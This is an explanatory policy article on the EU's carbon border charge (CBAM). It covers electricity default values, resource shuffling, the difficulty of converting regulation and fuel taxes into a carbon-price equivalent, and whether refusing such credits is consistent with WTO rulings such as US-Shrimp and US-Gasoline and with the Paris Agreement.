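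The EU has begun to correct a similar fault in the rules for electricity imported as a good. The default values for imported power counted only generation from fossil fuels. A country might get half its electricity from wind and half from coal plants emitting 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour. An importer using the default would pay for 0.9 tonnes, or €67.50, per megawatt-hour, as if the whole grid ran on coal. A law requiring more wind power would not have lowered the charge. Importers could declare actual emissions instead, but the European Commission found that they could hardly ever meet the conditions, such as showing that no part of the network was congested at the time.

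The Commission proposed to drop the congestion test and use the average for the whole grid, which in this case would halve the charge to €33.75. It wanted both changes to cover imports from 1 January 2026. EUbusiness reported that the December deal includes a revised method for electricity. With a grid average, a foreign rule that promotes clean power would lower the charge in the way Stern and Lankes describe.

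For the downstream goods due to join the scheme in 2028, the Commission's proposal counts only the emissions of the input materials. The importer of a steel radiator would pay for the emissions from making the steel but not for those from pressing and welding it into a radiator. An efficiency standard for radiator factories would therefore not change the bill. The Commission leaves out the factory's emissions because the EU ETS doesn't cover this stage of production in Europe either.

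Regulation also lowers the charge only after it has reduced emissions, which can take years. Stern and Lankes write that carbon content measures show "the impact of past policies on current emissions". Suppose a government passes a law in 2026 that requires steelworks to replace their blast furnaces by 2032. A mill may spend heavily on construction for several years while the old furnace keeps running at 2.0 tonnes. Its importers pay for all 2.0 tonnes until the new furnace starts up. If the government had introduced a carbon tax instead, importers could have deducted the tax from the charge starting in the first year.

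A European mill that is rebuilding its plant also needs allowances for everything the old furnace emits, so the delay doesn't put foreign mills at a disadvantage to European ones. A credible law that will transform a country's industry in six years does nothing to lower the charge now, but the EU never has to judge whether such a law is credible.

### Selling the cleanest output to Europe

Measured emissions can also make a producer look cleaner than it is. CBAM charges only for goods sold to the EU, while a new furnace changes the emissions of everything a mill makes. In the example, the cut at €60 cost €36 on every tonne of steel and saved €45 on each tonne exported to the EU. A mill with no legal duty to make the cut would profit from it only if it sold more than 80% of its steel to the EU. Most mills sell far less there, so many companies will find it cheaper to send the EU their cleaner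 steel than to cut emissions.

Suppose a company owns an electric mill that emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and a blast furnace that emits 2.0 tonnes. It sells Europe 500,000 tonnes a year from the blast furnace, and its importers would owe €75 million on that steel. If it supplies Europe from the electric mill instead and sells the blast furnace steel to its other customers, they would owe only €15 million on the European imports. Both plants produce as much as before, so total emissions are unchanged.

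This practice, known as resource shuffling, weakens the argument that measured emissions give foreign regulation enough credit. A country that makes every mill cut its emissions to 1.4 tonnes may face a higher charge than an unregulated country with a few clean mills and many dirty ones, if the clean mills can supply all of that country's exports to Europe.

The Commission's 2025 proposal mentions third countries that redirect low-emission goods to the EU without trying to decarbonise the rest of their production. It would let the Commission demand more evidence before importers could use actual emissions for particular goods from particular countries. The Commission would have to act within three months of finding sufficient evidence of a high risk of abuse. In a public consultation in summer 2025, most respondents said that importers could circumvent the existing scheme.

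The proposal also deals with false or misleading figures. A company with two mills might claim that steel from the dirtier one came from the cleaner one, so authorities could ask for proof that the goods were made at the declared plant in the declared period. For goods whose emissions vary widely, importers might have to supply this proof with every declaration.

Another change concerns pre-consumer scrap, the offcuts left when factories process metal. The existing rules treat this scrap as having no emissions, so a foreign producer can melt down offcuts and report very low emissions for the new metal, even if making the original metal released a lot of CO2. European producers have already paid for those emissions through the EU ETS. The Commission proposed to count them for imports too, but to leave scrap from discarded products at zero so as not to discourage recycling.

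The member states went further in the negotiating position they adopted in June, the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Under it, "harmful resource shuffling" occurs when a company controls several sites with materially different emissions and deliberately exports its cleanest goods to the EU. The definition applies only if the company also has no structural plan to decarbonise the rest of its production of those goods and faces no carbon price comparable to the EU's.

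The Commission would decide which goods and countries to watch by looking at how much emissions vary among a country's exports, how large those exports are and how much companies could gain by shuffling. It would also consider the country's climate ambition, which is one of the few ways foreign climate policy itself could affect the charge. A government with a binding standard for all its steelworks could presumably cite it as a sign of ambition, and a company could cite its compliance plan as a decarbonisation strategy. Neither would earn a deduction, but both could help importers keep the right to declare actual emissions.

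Importers who could not show that no harmful shuffling had occurred would have to use default values. With a default of 2.2 tonnes, steel from the electric mill would incur a charge of €165 per tonne instead of €30. This should deter shuffling, but it could also hurt clean producers that have done nothing wrong but can't easily prove it. The Council of the EU asked that the evidence required be proportionate to the risk, and left the details to later rules.

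It is unclear how much of this survived the negotiations. EUbusiness reports that the December deal improves traceability and tackles "evidence-based abuse", but neither its report nor Reuters's mentions resource shuffling by name.

Even the Council's definition would miss some shuffling, because it describes a company that controls several sites, and clean and dirty mills often belong to different owners. As the charge rises, European buyers will tend to choose steel from clean mills because it requires fewer certificates, and dirty mills will sell more elsewhere. The effect on emissions is the same as when one company rearranges its own deliveries, but the Council's text would not treat it as abuse, because no company has set up an arrangement to avoid the charge.

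## Why regulation is hard to convert into a carbon price

When the European Commission first proposed the charge, its *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) accepted that countries all over the world also cut emissions through regulation. It left regulation out of the deduction because of "conceptual difficulties in determining the equivalence" between carbon prices and non-price measures.

The report adds that most countries, like the EU, use both prices and regulation, but doesn't explain why this matters. Presumably, ignoring regulatory costs does little harm if producers on both sides of the border bear them. That holds only where the costs are similar, and a country that relies on standards instead of a carbon price may well impose higher costs. Because the EU also regulates its own producers, a deduction is harder to design: the EU would have to convert its own rules into a price as well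 as the foreign ones. If foreign rules cost a mill €36 per tonne of steel and EU rules cost its European rival €6, a fair deduction would be €30.

Neither reason explains why the EU also refuses to deduct fuel excise, which is a payment and much easier to convert.

### Four prices for the same rule

Suppose a government requires a mill to cut its emissions from 2.0 to 1.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. Cutting the first 0.4 tonnes costs €30 per tonne of CO2, and cutting the last 0.2 tonnes costs €120 per tonne of CO2, so the mill spends €36 per tonne of steel. There are at least four ways to express this cost as a carbon price.

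Dividing the €36 by the 0.6 tonnes avoided gives an average cost of €60 per tonne of CO2. This is a good measure of whether the rule cuts emissions cheaply.

The last tonne avoided costs €120, so a carbon price would have to be about that high to bring the mill down to 1.4 tonnes. That price would cut emissions as much as the rule does, but it would cost the mill far more. The mill would spend the same €36 on cuts and pay another €168 on the 1.4 tonnes it still emitted.

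Dividing the €36 by the remaining 1.4 tonnes gives about €26 per tonne. A carbon tax at that rate on those emissions would cost the mill as much as the rule does.

In the last method, economists use a model of the national economy to estimate the country's emissions with and without the rule. They then take the rule out of the model and raise a uniform carbon price until emissions fall by the same amount. If the country makes 10 million tonnes of steel a year, the rule avoids 6 million tonnes of CO2. Coal-fired power stations might be able to avoid that much by switching to gas at €20 per tonne. The rule would then be equivalent to a carbon price of €20, even though no steelworks would cut emissions at that price. In a country that already runs on hydropower, the cuts might have to come from the steelworks, and the same rule would be equivalent to a carbon price of €120.

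The table applies each price to the mill's remaining 1.4 tonnes. At a certificate price of €75, and ignoring the EU's free allowances, the importer owes €105 before any deduction.

| Method | Equivalent price per tonne of CO2 | Deduction per tonne of steel | Importer's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per tonne avoided | €60 | €84 | €21 |
| Cost of the last tonne avoided | €120 | €105 (the whole bill) | €0 |
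| Cost spread over remaining emissions | €26 | €36 | €69 |
| Modelled price for the same national cut | €20 | €28 | €77 |

The bill for the same mill under the same rule ranges from nothing to €77, depending on the method. The methods give different results because they measure different things, so better data would not remove the difference.

But choosing a method is less of a "conceptual" difficulty than the Commission suggested, because the EU could choose one by deciding what the deduction is for. Article 9 already credits the average net payment per tonne emitted, and the closest equivalent for a rule is to spread its cost over the remaining emissions. The Global Climate Policy Project's *Putting Climate Coalitions into Practice* (2026), a Harvard and MIT proposal for countries to align their carbon prices, makes a similar choice. It compares carbon pricing systems by the average cost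 per tonne emitted because its main aim is fair competition between firms.

The choice has an odd result for strict rules. If a government made the mill cut from 2.0 to 0.2 tonnes at a cost of €180 per tonne of steel, the equivalent price would be €900 per tonne of CO2. The importer would owe only €15 on the remaining 0.2 tonnes, so the deduction could not exceed €15, a twelfth of the mill's costs. The mill under the milder rule would get credit for all of its €36. As the comparison with European mills showed, even the €36 credit would give imports an advantage over European steel made with the same cuts.

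### What would have happened without the rule

The calculation so far assumes that the mill would have gone on emitting 2.0 tonnes without the rule. Suppose instead that it would have made the €30 cuts anyway because its customers wanted cleaner steel. The rule is then responsible for only 0.2 tonnes of avoided emissions and €24 of cost. This makes the rule look stricter when measured by the average cost per tonne avoided, which doubles to €120, but weaker when measured by the cost spread over remaining emissions, which falls from €26 to about €17.

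Nobody can observe the baseline, which is what a mill would have emitted under different laws. Boute notes that Stern and Lankes list the choice of baseline among the main obstacles to calculating a carbon-price equivalent. The baseline would also be negotiated. An exporting country would gain from a high baseline, because it makes the country's rules look costly and effective, while European steelmakers would gain from a low one. The legal scholars Dominioni and Esty, in *Designing Effective Border Carbon Adjustment Mechanisms* (2023), expect disputes over method for similar reasons.

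Most plants also face several policies at once. Suppose the mill's government also charges a carbon tax of €40 a tonne. The tax alone would have led the mill to make the cuts that cost €30 a tonne. If the EU attributes those cuts to the tax, the standard accounts for only the remaining 0.2 tonnes, which cost €24 to cut. If it attributes them to the standard, the standard accounts for all 0.6 tonnes and the full €36. Neither answer is wrong, but crediting both policies in full would count 0.4 tonnes twice.

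Economists can deal with some of this by linking models, an approach described in *Options for assessing and comparing climate change mitigation policies across countries*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Detailed models of single sectors, such as the energy system, estimate how price and non-price policies affect emissions. Economists then feed these estimates into a model of the whole economy, which captures knock-on effects and lowers the risk of double counting. They can check the models' assumptions against studies of what past policies achieved.

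This could give a reasonable estimate of what a country's policies achieve together, but a border charge needs a figure for the steel in one shipment. A national estimate also hides large differences between plants. Suppose half of a country's mills already emitted 1.4 tonnes before the standard and spent nothing to meet it, while the other half spent €36. A uniform deduction based on the €18 average would be too large for the first group and too small for the second.

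Another problem, which Stern and Lankes also mention, is that some rules cut emissions but have other aims. A city might order a steelworks to close its coke ovens to reduce smog, which would also cut CO2 emissions. If the EU credited the full cost of closing them, it would be treating spending on clean air as climate policy. It could credit part of the cost, but there is no obvious way to decide how much. If it credited only laws with a declared climate purpose, governments would have an incentive to claim that purpose for other laws.

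### What the rule cost the firm

A certifier can check the record of a carbon payment, but the cost of complying with a standard is an estimate even when the invoices are genuine.

For example, a mill that makes a million tonnes of steel a year buys a €500 million furnace that will last 20 years and avoids 0.6 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel. With a cost of capital of 5%, the furnace costs about €40 million a year, or €67 per tonne of CO2 avoided. At 10%, the same furnace costs about €59 million a year, or €98 per tonne. The first figure is below the EU's carbon price and the second is well above it. The furnace may also save fuel, make better steel or replace one that was due for scrapping, and someone would have to subtract the value of each benefit from the cost.

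A firm knows more about its compliance costs than any outsider, and a deduction would reward it for reporting high ones. Regulators struggle to estimate these costs even for their own industries. Boute cites research on air pollution rules that found a lack of comprehensive data on the cost of treatment technologies, and large gaps between the costs regulators forecast and those firms bore. The EU would face the same problem abroad, across many legal systems, and could inspect only the records that firms chose to submit.

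Some regulations resemble a carbon price more than a furnace standard does. India's "Perform, Achieve and Trade" (PAT) scheme, for example, sets energy efficiency targets for industrial plants and lets them trade certificates for the energy they save. The scheme has no explicit carbon price, but Næss-Schmidt (2026) writes in *Next Steps for the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* that including its cost would be difficult "but not necessarily impossible".

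The certificates at least have a market price. Each represents one tonne of oil equivalent, a unit of energy. At €20 per certificate, a plant that saved coal would be paying about €5 per tonne of CO2, because that much energy from coal releases about four tonnes. A plant that saved natural gas, which releases less CO2 for the same energy, would be paying about €8.50. The EU could make this conversion for each plant, but the result would leave out what plants spent to meet their targets without trading, the part of the cost that most resembles ordinary regulation.

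### What the official metrics count

International organisations already publish several measures of how strongly countries price carbon. They have not solved the problem of converting regulation into a carbon price, so the EU cannot borrow a method from them.

The OECD's effective carbon rate adds up carbon taxes, allowance prices and fuel excise, all expressed per tonne of CO2. It measures how much a firm saves by emitting one tonne less. According to Næss-Schmidt, the OECD's survey covers 79 countries with 82% of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, and the OECD's *Effective Carbon Rates 2025* (2025) includes 34 emissions trading systems. Fuel excise makes a large difference to the totals. The Point, an Australian news site, reports from the 2025 edition that carbon taxes and trading systems covered 27% in 2023, up from 15% in 2018, and that adding fuel excise raises the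 2023 figure to 44%. (The article treats these as shares of countries, but they are shares of emissions.)

Two variants correct for omissions in the basic rate. The effective average carbon rate accounts for free allowances, though only for broad sectors. The net effective carbon rate subtracts government support for fossil fuels.

*Measuring Total Carbon Pricing* (Agnolucci and colleagues, 2023) sets out the World Bank's total carbon price, which includes carbon taxes, allowance prices, fuel excise, fuel subsidies and departures from the normal rate of VAT. It counts them whatever the government's purpose, so it avoids the problem of mixed aims. But Global Climate Policy Project researchers point out that it does not adjust for free allowances, which can cancel most of a carbon price.

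The researchers' own measure, the effective carbon cost, does make this adjustment. It multiplies the headline price by the share of an industry's emissions that the price covers, and then by the share of the cost that free allocation does not offset. In 2025, the allowance price was about $83 in the EU and $9 in China, a gap of $74. For steel, the effective cost was about $37 in the EU and six cents in China, so the gap was half as large. Steelworks in Germany and Norway are in the same carbon market and faced the same allowance price, but their effective cost was $44 in Germany and less than $3 in Norway. Carbon prices are already in money per tonne and still need this much correction, so regulation would need much more.

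| Metric | Carbon taxes and allowance prices | Fuel excise | Fuel subsidies | Free allowances | Standards and bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD effective carbon rate | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| OECD effective average carbon rate | Yes | Yes | No | Subtracted | No |
| OECD net effective carbon rate | Yes | Yes | Subtracted | No | No |
| World Bank total carbon price | Yes | Yes | Subtracted | No | No |
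| Effective carbon cost | Yes | No | No | Subtracted | No |

The last column supports the Commission, and Boute relies on it heavily. He also cites a 2023 study in which Benson and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no accepted method for converting a mix of standards, incentives and public investment into a carbon cost for products.

However, the omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because these metrics exist to measure prices, and their designers may have left standards out without trying to convert them. Agnolucci and colleagues object to the conversion in principle, arguing that treating regulation as equivalent to a price would misrepresent the incentives it creates and undervalue its main role, which is to complement prices. In the example, the standard gives the mill no reason to go below 1.4 tonnes, whereas a carbon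 price would reward every further cut. A single number cannot express both what the rule has cost and the lack of that incentive.

### The search for a common method

Governments have asked for a method that covers regulation too. The IMF and OECD's *Delivering Climate Mitigation under Diverse National Policy Approaches* (2022), written for the G7, recommended a broader inventory of climate policies and an agreed way to estimate their effect on emissions. It also suggested a common metric for comparing them, such as the carbon-price equivalent.

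The OECD's Inclusive Forum on Carbon Mitigation Approaches, which has 60 members, has taken on much of this work. In December 2025 it released the first edition of its Climate Policy Database, with checked data for 38 countries and about 1,600 policy instruments, according to Al-Bia Wal-Tanmia's *New Climate Policy Database maps mitigation policies across the 60 IFCMA countries* (2025). The database includes technology and performance standards as well as taxes, subsidies and trading systems. It would help the EU identify which rules apply to a foreign steelworks, but not what they are worth per tonne.

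In January 2026 the forum published *Analysing the international spillovers related to climate change mitigation policies*, a framework for studying how one country's policies affect emissions and economies elsewhere, including through carbon leakage. The OECD's *Unpacking how international co-operation shapes carbon leakage and economic spillovers across borders*, the programme for the forum's online session on 6 November, announced new modelling of how these effects change when different groups of countries act together. Such models could help governments judge whether a coalition would reduce leakage, but they don't produce a price that an importer could deduct.

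The forum also works on carbon intensity, the emissions released per tonne of product. The OECD's *Designing carbon intensity metrics*, a session on 17 November, covered how such measures affect firms' costs and how countries could make them compatible. The EU has directed its support to this work. The European Commission's *Application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) describes a voluntary contribution that led to two forum papers in June 2025 on making emissions data and verification systems interoperable. Better emissions data would make it easier for regulated producers to prove that their goods are clean, so the EU is improving its alternative to a carbon-price equivalent rather than developing such an equivalent.

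### Whether to count fuel taxes and subsidies

Few scholars in this debate want the EU to convert every standard into a price now. Dominioni and Esty, who favour a wider deduction, consider such conversion too problematic until better methods exist. They disagree with the defenders of the EU's rule mainly about indirect carbon prices.

*Border Carbon Adjustments in the EU* (Marcu, Mehling and Cosbey, 2020) argues for a narrow deduction that credits only carbon pricing, because this would be administratively simpler. To credit coal phase-outs or performance standards, officials would have to follow the regulations of many trading partners and calculate the cost of each per tonne. The paper acknowledges that a narrow deduction does little to encourage other kinds of good climate policy. In a 2023 follow-up, Marcu and colleagues extended the argument against crediting to everything except carbon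 taxes and emissions trading, and proposed that a foreign price should qualify if it works like the EU ETS.

The argument about administrative burden applies less well to fuel taxes, because converting them is mostly arithmetic, as the earlier diesel example showed, and doesn't require estimating a baseline or valuing a furnace. Certifiers could check the payment against tax receipts, as they do for a carbon tax.

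Dominioni and Esty would therefore count fuel taxes and subtract fuel subsidies. They point out that trade authorities have long calculated foreign subsidies when investigating unfair competition. Boute agrees, and cites OECD and World Bank metrics as proof that the calculation is possible. He adds that many developing countries have no carbon tax and lack the institutions to run an emissions market, but tax fuel fairly heavily.

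Subsidies are at least as important to their argument. A government could tax its steelworks' emissions and return most of the money by subsidising their coal. Under Article 9, compensation counts only if it has reduced the carbon price itself, and Boute thinks general fuel subsidies will usually not count. The importer could then deduct the full carbon tax from the border charge. Agnolucci and colleagues found that governments often change other energy taxes when they introduce a carbon price, so a deduction that ignores those taxes may credit an increase that firms never paid.

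But subsidies are harder to measure than taxes. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which publishes yearly estimates, counts direct support to producers and any policy that keeps the retail price of fuel below its supply cost. For a fuel the country could export, the supply cost includes the export revenue it gives up. If a gas-exporting country sells gas to its own factories at €10 per megawatt-hour and could export it for €25, the IMF's approach treats the €15 difference as a subsidy. Burning a megawatt-hour of gas releases about 0.2 tonnes of CO2, so the subsidy amounts to a negative carbon price of €75 per tonne, enough to cancel a carbon tax as high as the EU's price. The exporting government could reply that it sells the gas at a profit and subsidises nobody. The result depends on which reference price is used, and export prices can double within a year.

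It is also hard to decide which measures to count. Global Climate Policy Project researchers left fiscal measures such as grants out of their calculations, partly because many of them have no transparent price equivalent per tonne. They warn that the calculation could become intractable unless governments first agree which measures to include. A research grant, for instance, may benefit other countries as the knowledge spreads, while a grant to install equipment mainly helps the country's own producers.

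A wider deduction would also have to account for Europe's own fuel taxes. Boute argues that the EU should credit only the difference between the net carbon prices that foreign and European producers pay. If a foreign mill pays fuel taxes worth €8 per tonne of CO2 and a European mill pays €5, the importer should deduct €3, because both mills pay the other €5. If the foreign mill pays only €2, the importer would, by the same logic, pay €3 more. The EU would also need a single European figure for each industry, although member states set their own fuel taxes above a common minimum and grant their own exemptions.

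Counting fuel taxes might therefore change less than the world's fuel tax revenue suggests. Fuel taxes make up most of the world's carbon pricing, as Boute says, but Næss-Schmidt notes that both kinds of carbon pricing fall mainly on road transport and other domestic uses such as heating. Steelworks and smelters burn little petrol or diesel, so the deduction for fuel taxes on CBAM goods could be small even before the EU subtracted its own fuel taxes. Exporters from countries with large fuel subsidies could end up paying more.

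*How Carbon Border Adjustments Might Drive Global Climate Policy Momentum*, a brief from the American research institute Resources for the Future, treats the choice as partly political. It asks whether the EU should credit energy taxes according to the carbon content of the fuel, and observes that refusing protects European producers but may look like an attempt to force the EU's policy design on others. It also finds "vexing implementation issues" in crediting regulation that raises costs. The Commission can cite those difficulties to defend its refusal to credit standards, but it needs a different defence for fuel taxes, because it could convert them into a carbon price.

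## Whether trade and climate law permit the refusal

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's (WTO's) main treaty on goods, forbids members to discriminate between one another's products but allows exceptions for environmental measures. According to Boute's review of the legal literature, most trade lawyers expect CBAM to conflict with the GATT's basic duties, because it credits only carbon prices and exempts a few countries. The EU would then have to rely on the exceptions.

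### Equal treatment of imports

Under the most-favoured-nation duty in Article I of the GATT, if the EU gives an advantage to goods from one country, it must give the same advantage to like goods from every other WTO member. Article III adds the duty of national treatment, which requires the EU to treat imports no less favourably than like European goods.

The exemption for countries in the EU ETS or linked to it is easy to challenge under Article I. Importers of Norwegian aluminium buy no certificates, while importers of aluminium from most other countries do. Boute reports that the legal scholars Venzke and Vidigal see the exemption as a clear advantage that the EU does not extend unconditionally to others. In theory, any country could qualify by linking its carbon market to the EU's. But Marín Durán argues that a condition open to everyone on paper can still breach Article I if it harms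 some countries' exports in practice, and Espa and Holzer take a similar view.

The deduction doesn't name specific countries, but a mill can pay a carbon price only if its government charges one. In the earlier example, two foreign mills bore equal climate costs at home, but the importer owed €30 more on a tonne of steel from the regulated mill than on a tonne from the taxed mill. Venzke and Vidigal argue that such a rule may discriminate, because it requires a system of monetary payments and so excludes governments that cut emissions without one.

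They treat this as a national treatment problem, and Espa and Holzer base their argument about a double carbon cost on the same duty. But a comparison with European mills gives them little support, because European mills cannot deduct the cost of meeting a standard either. The EU will find it harder to explain the €30 gap between the two foreign mills, which raises a question under Article I.

Lawyers also disagree about what kind of charge CBAM is. Garg (2026), in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*, explains that WTO members have promised not to raise customs duties above agreed maximum rates. If CBAM counts as a customs duty, it could breach those limits regardless of what it deducts. Under the usual test, which Magnaghi (2026) sets out in *The CBAM Regulation and US BCA proposals*, a charge is a border measure if importing the goods triggers it, and an internal charge if their later sale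 or use does. CBAM looks more like a border measure. The GATT lets a member collect the equivalent of an internal tax at the border. To rely on this, the EU would have to show that buying allowances under the EU ETS amounts to paying such a tax.

Magnaghi expects the deduction, the exemptions, the choice of products and the method of calculating emissions all to breach Articles I and III. *The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, an article in *European Papers*, instead finds the scheme compatible with WTO law overall.

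### Exceptions for environmental measures

Article XX allows a member to keep a measure that breaches the other articles if the measure passes two tests. First, it must fall into one of the listed categories, which include measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health" and measures "relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources". Boute expects the EU to pass this test fairly easily.

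The second test comes from the article's opening paragraph, which lawyers call the chapeau. A government must not apply the measure in a way that causes "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or use it as a disguised restriction on trade.

At a WTO meeting in July, the EU called CBAM a "climate-oriented, environmental policy tool" (European External Action Service, *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, 2026). It has little choice but to defend the scheme on environmental grounds, because protecting domestic steelmakers from competition is not one of the exceptions listed in Article XX. The EU therefore has to argue that equal carbon costs matter because they prevent leakage.

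### The shrimp and turtle dispute

The leading case on the chapeau is US–Shrimp. In 1987 the United States began requiring its shrimp trawlers to fit turtle excluder devices (TEDs), which let sea turtles escape from the net. Two years later, Congress passed Section 609, which banned shrimp imports from countries the US government had not certified as protecting turtles.

Officials at first applied the ban only to the Caribbean and the western Atlantic. *US Shrimp*, a commentary on the case, reports that the US Court of International Trade found no basis in the law for this limit and refused the government's request for more time. The State Department then tried to admit individual shipments of shrimp caught with TEDs, even from uncertified countries, but the court soon blocked this too. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

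In 1998 the WTO's appeal court, the Appellate Body, accepted that the ban served to conserve an exhaustible natural resource, but the United States lost on the chapeau for several reasons. Officials certified only countries that required TEDs, without asking whether other measures might protect turtles just as well in different waters. The ban also kept out shrimp that boats from uncertified countries had caught with TEDs, which did not protect turtles. And the United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had made no serious effort to negotiate with the four complainants. It had given Caribbean countries three years and technical help to adopt TEDs, but gave the Asian complainants about four months. *Understanding the WTO*, the organisation's guide, says that the United States lost because it discriminated between members, not because it tried to protect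 the environment.

The United States kept both the law and the ban but issued new guidelines in July 1999. A country could now win certification without requiring TEDs if it showed that it enforced a "comparably effective" programme. Officials had to take full account of differences in fishing conditions. They also had to certify countries whose shrimp fishing posed no threat to turtles, for instance because no turtles lived in their waters.

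Malaysia also challenged the new version, on grounds set out in the WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2001). It argued that the United States should have been required to conclude an international agreement before enforcing a ban. Otherwise, it said, any country could offer talks on its own terms, fail to reach agreement and impose those terms anyway. Malaysia also objected that the guidelines dealt only with shrimp trawling, while its turtles died in nets meant for fish.

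The Appellate Body ruled for the United States. It held that serious negotiation in good faith was enough. Its reason, according to IATP, an American policy institute, was that an agreement might prove impossible despite such efforts. It also found the new guidelines flexible enough to account for conditions in each exporting country.

The two rulings distinguish between requiring other countries to adopt the same programme and requiring them to achieve the same result. Suppose one country makes its trawlers use TEDs and another closes its fishing grounds whenever turtles gather there. If both save the same number of turtles, the original practice would have admitted only the first country's shrimp, while the revised guidelines could admit shrimp from both. The comparison is based on the effect on turtles, so it doesn't matter which programme costs fishermen more.

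### Comparable effectiveness and the carbon charge

Of CBAM's provisions, the country exemption most resembles the practice the Appellate Body condemned, because to qualify a country has to join the EU ETS or link its own system to it. According to Boute, Marín Durán argues that the EU could be using its market power to make others adopt essentially the same carbon pricing policy. The deduction is more flexible because it also covers carbon taxes and baseline-and-credit systems. Espa and Holzer still think the EU could be accused of arbitrariness for ignoring every other kind of climate policy.

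Boute answers that a panel should look at the whole scheme, including the fact that foreign regulation reduces the charge when it reduces measured emissions. CBAM avoids a mistake in the original shrimp ban because an importer can show how cleanly a particular mill produced its steel, whatever the EU thinks of the country's laws.

A complainant could reply that the revised shrimp rules went further. Once the United States had certified a country's alternative programme, that country's shrimp entered on the same terms as shrimp from a country that required TEDs. Suppose one country uses a standard to cut its steelworks' emissions to 1.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, and another reaches the same level with a carbon tax equal to the EU price of €75. Both programmes cut emissions equally, but the importer owes €105 per tonne on the first country's steel and nothing on the second's.

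The EU would say that the effects differ. The taxed mill has paid for its remaining 1.4 tonnes and has to recover the money from its customers. The regulated mill has paid nothing for them, so without a border charge it could undercut European mills and take over some of their production. The two programmes are therefore comparable if CBAM is meant to make steel cleaner, but not if it is meant to make buyers pay for the emissions that remain. The EU designed it to make buyers pay, which serves an environmental purpose because of the risk of leakage.

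That defence doesn't cover the mill that had to spend €120 per tonne of CO2 to cut its emissions. The mill ended up €27 worse off than its European competitor, and a charge €27 lower would still have stopped it from undercutting that competitor. A panel could therefore ask how the extra €27 helps prevent leakage. The EU could reply that it has no reliable way to calculate that amount.

### When administrative difficulty is an excuse

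The United States tried a similar defence in US–Gasoline, a case that Venezuela and Brazil brought and the Appellate Body decided in 1996. American rules required refiners to keep gasoline at least as clean as it had been in 1990. A domestic refiner could generally use its own 1990 record as the baseline, but most foreign refiners had to use the average for the US market. A foreign refinery whose gasoline had been dirtier than average therefore had to make it cleaner, while an American refinery with equally dirty gasoline did not.

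The United States argued that it could not properly check foreign refiners' records or enforce individual baselines abroad. The panel and the Appellate Body rejected this argument. Boute recounts that they found alternatives "reasonably available" because governments had "established techniques" for checking information from other countries and relied on them in ordinary trade. The Appellate Body also faulted the United States for not exploring cooperation with the Venezuelan and Brazilian governments. It noted that the United States had spared its own refiners the cost of the average baseline without considering what that baseline would cost foreign refiners.

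The EU already accepts measured emissions data from individual foreign plants, which the United States refused to do. Its default values are more open to legal challenge, because where verifiers are scarce, a complainant could argue that exporters can't in practice use the individual baseline the EU offers them.

Boute thinks the EU can distinguish its refusal to credit non-price measures from the gasoline case. Checking a refinery's records was a familiar task, but there is no established technique for converting a standard into a carbon price. He concludes that, until one exists, limiting the deduction to prices is not arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. If governments agreed on a method, the EU could no longer rely on this argument.

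Espa, Holzer and Marín Durán still see a risk of discrimination in the costs that measured emissions leave out. Critics could also use the gasoline ruling to argue that the EU has not made enough effort. The United States lost that case partly because it had not tried to solve the problem with the governments concerned, and the EU has invested in comparable emissions data instead of a method for crediting regulation. The EU could also remove part of the difficulty by deciding what the deduction is for. On balance, Boute's conclusion seems right for now. A panel would probably hesitate to fault the EU for omitting a deduction with no agreed method of calculation, especially when the scheme already rewards lower emissions.

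Boute thinks a WTO panel could find it discriminatory for the EU to exclude indirect carbon prices such as fuel taxes. The OECD and the World Bank already convert fuel taxes into amounts per tonne of CO2, so the EU can't claim that no method exists. He also rejects the proposal by Marcu and colleagues to credit only policies that work like the EU ETS, because the US–Shrimp ruling condemned a "single, rigid and unbending requirement" that others adopt essentially the same programme.

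The EU can reply that a European steelworks cannot deduct the fuel tax it pays from what it owes for allowances either. That answers a complaint about national treatment, but not a complaint that the EU treats one foreign country worse than another. A carbon tax in one country and an equal excise duty in another give drivers the same reason to use less diesel, but only the carbon tax can qualify for a deduction from the border charge. The EU would struggle to justify the difference on environmental grounds. It might be able to allow deductions for excise duty too, because steelworks burn so little taxed fuel that the deductions would be small.

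### The objection from the Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country set its own climate target and choose its own policies, and it does not rank carbon pricing above other methods. Critics say the EU undermines this freedom by rewarding one method. Some of the pressure is intentional, as Boute shows by quoting the EU's description of CBAM as a tool to push other countries towards stricter climate measures. He again defends CBAM by arguing that the charge depends on measured emissions, so any policy that reduces emissions lowers the charge. This is a fair answer for emission standards, but governments that rely on fuel taxes get no credit for the money their producers pay.

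The climate treaties also say that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", meaning that every country should help protect the climate but developed countries should take the lead. The Paris Agreement says that developing countries should continue to increase their efforts, and that the least developed countries "may" prepare strategies for low emissions. CBAM doesn't distinguish between countries by level of development, so it charges the same price per tonne of CO2 on aluminium from Mozambique, one of the least developed countries, as on aluminium from Canada.

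Marín Durán considers this at odds with the Paris Agreement. She also objects that the EU would spend money raised from developing countries' emissions on its own green recovery. Other scholars propose using the revenue to help those countries clean up their industries.

Crediting regulation would give governments more freedom to choose their policies, but it would not lighten the burden on the poorest countries, because a country with few climate rules of any kind would have nothing to credit. The article in European Papers recommends special treatment for the least developed countries, which would lighten their burden without giving other countries more choice. Boute warns that treating countries differently could conflict with WTO law, and that lower charges would weaken the protection against leakage.

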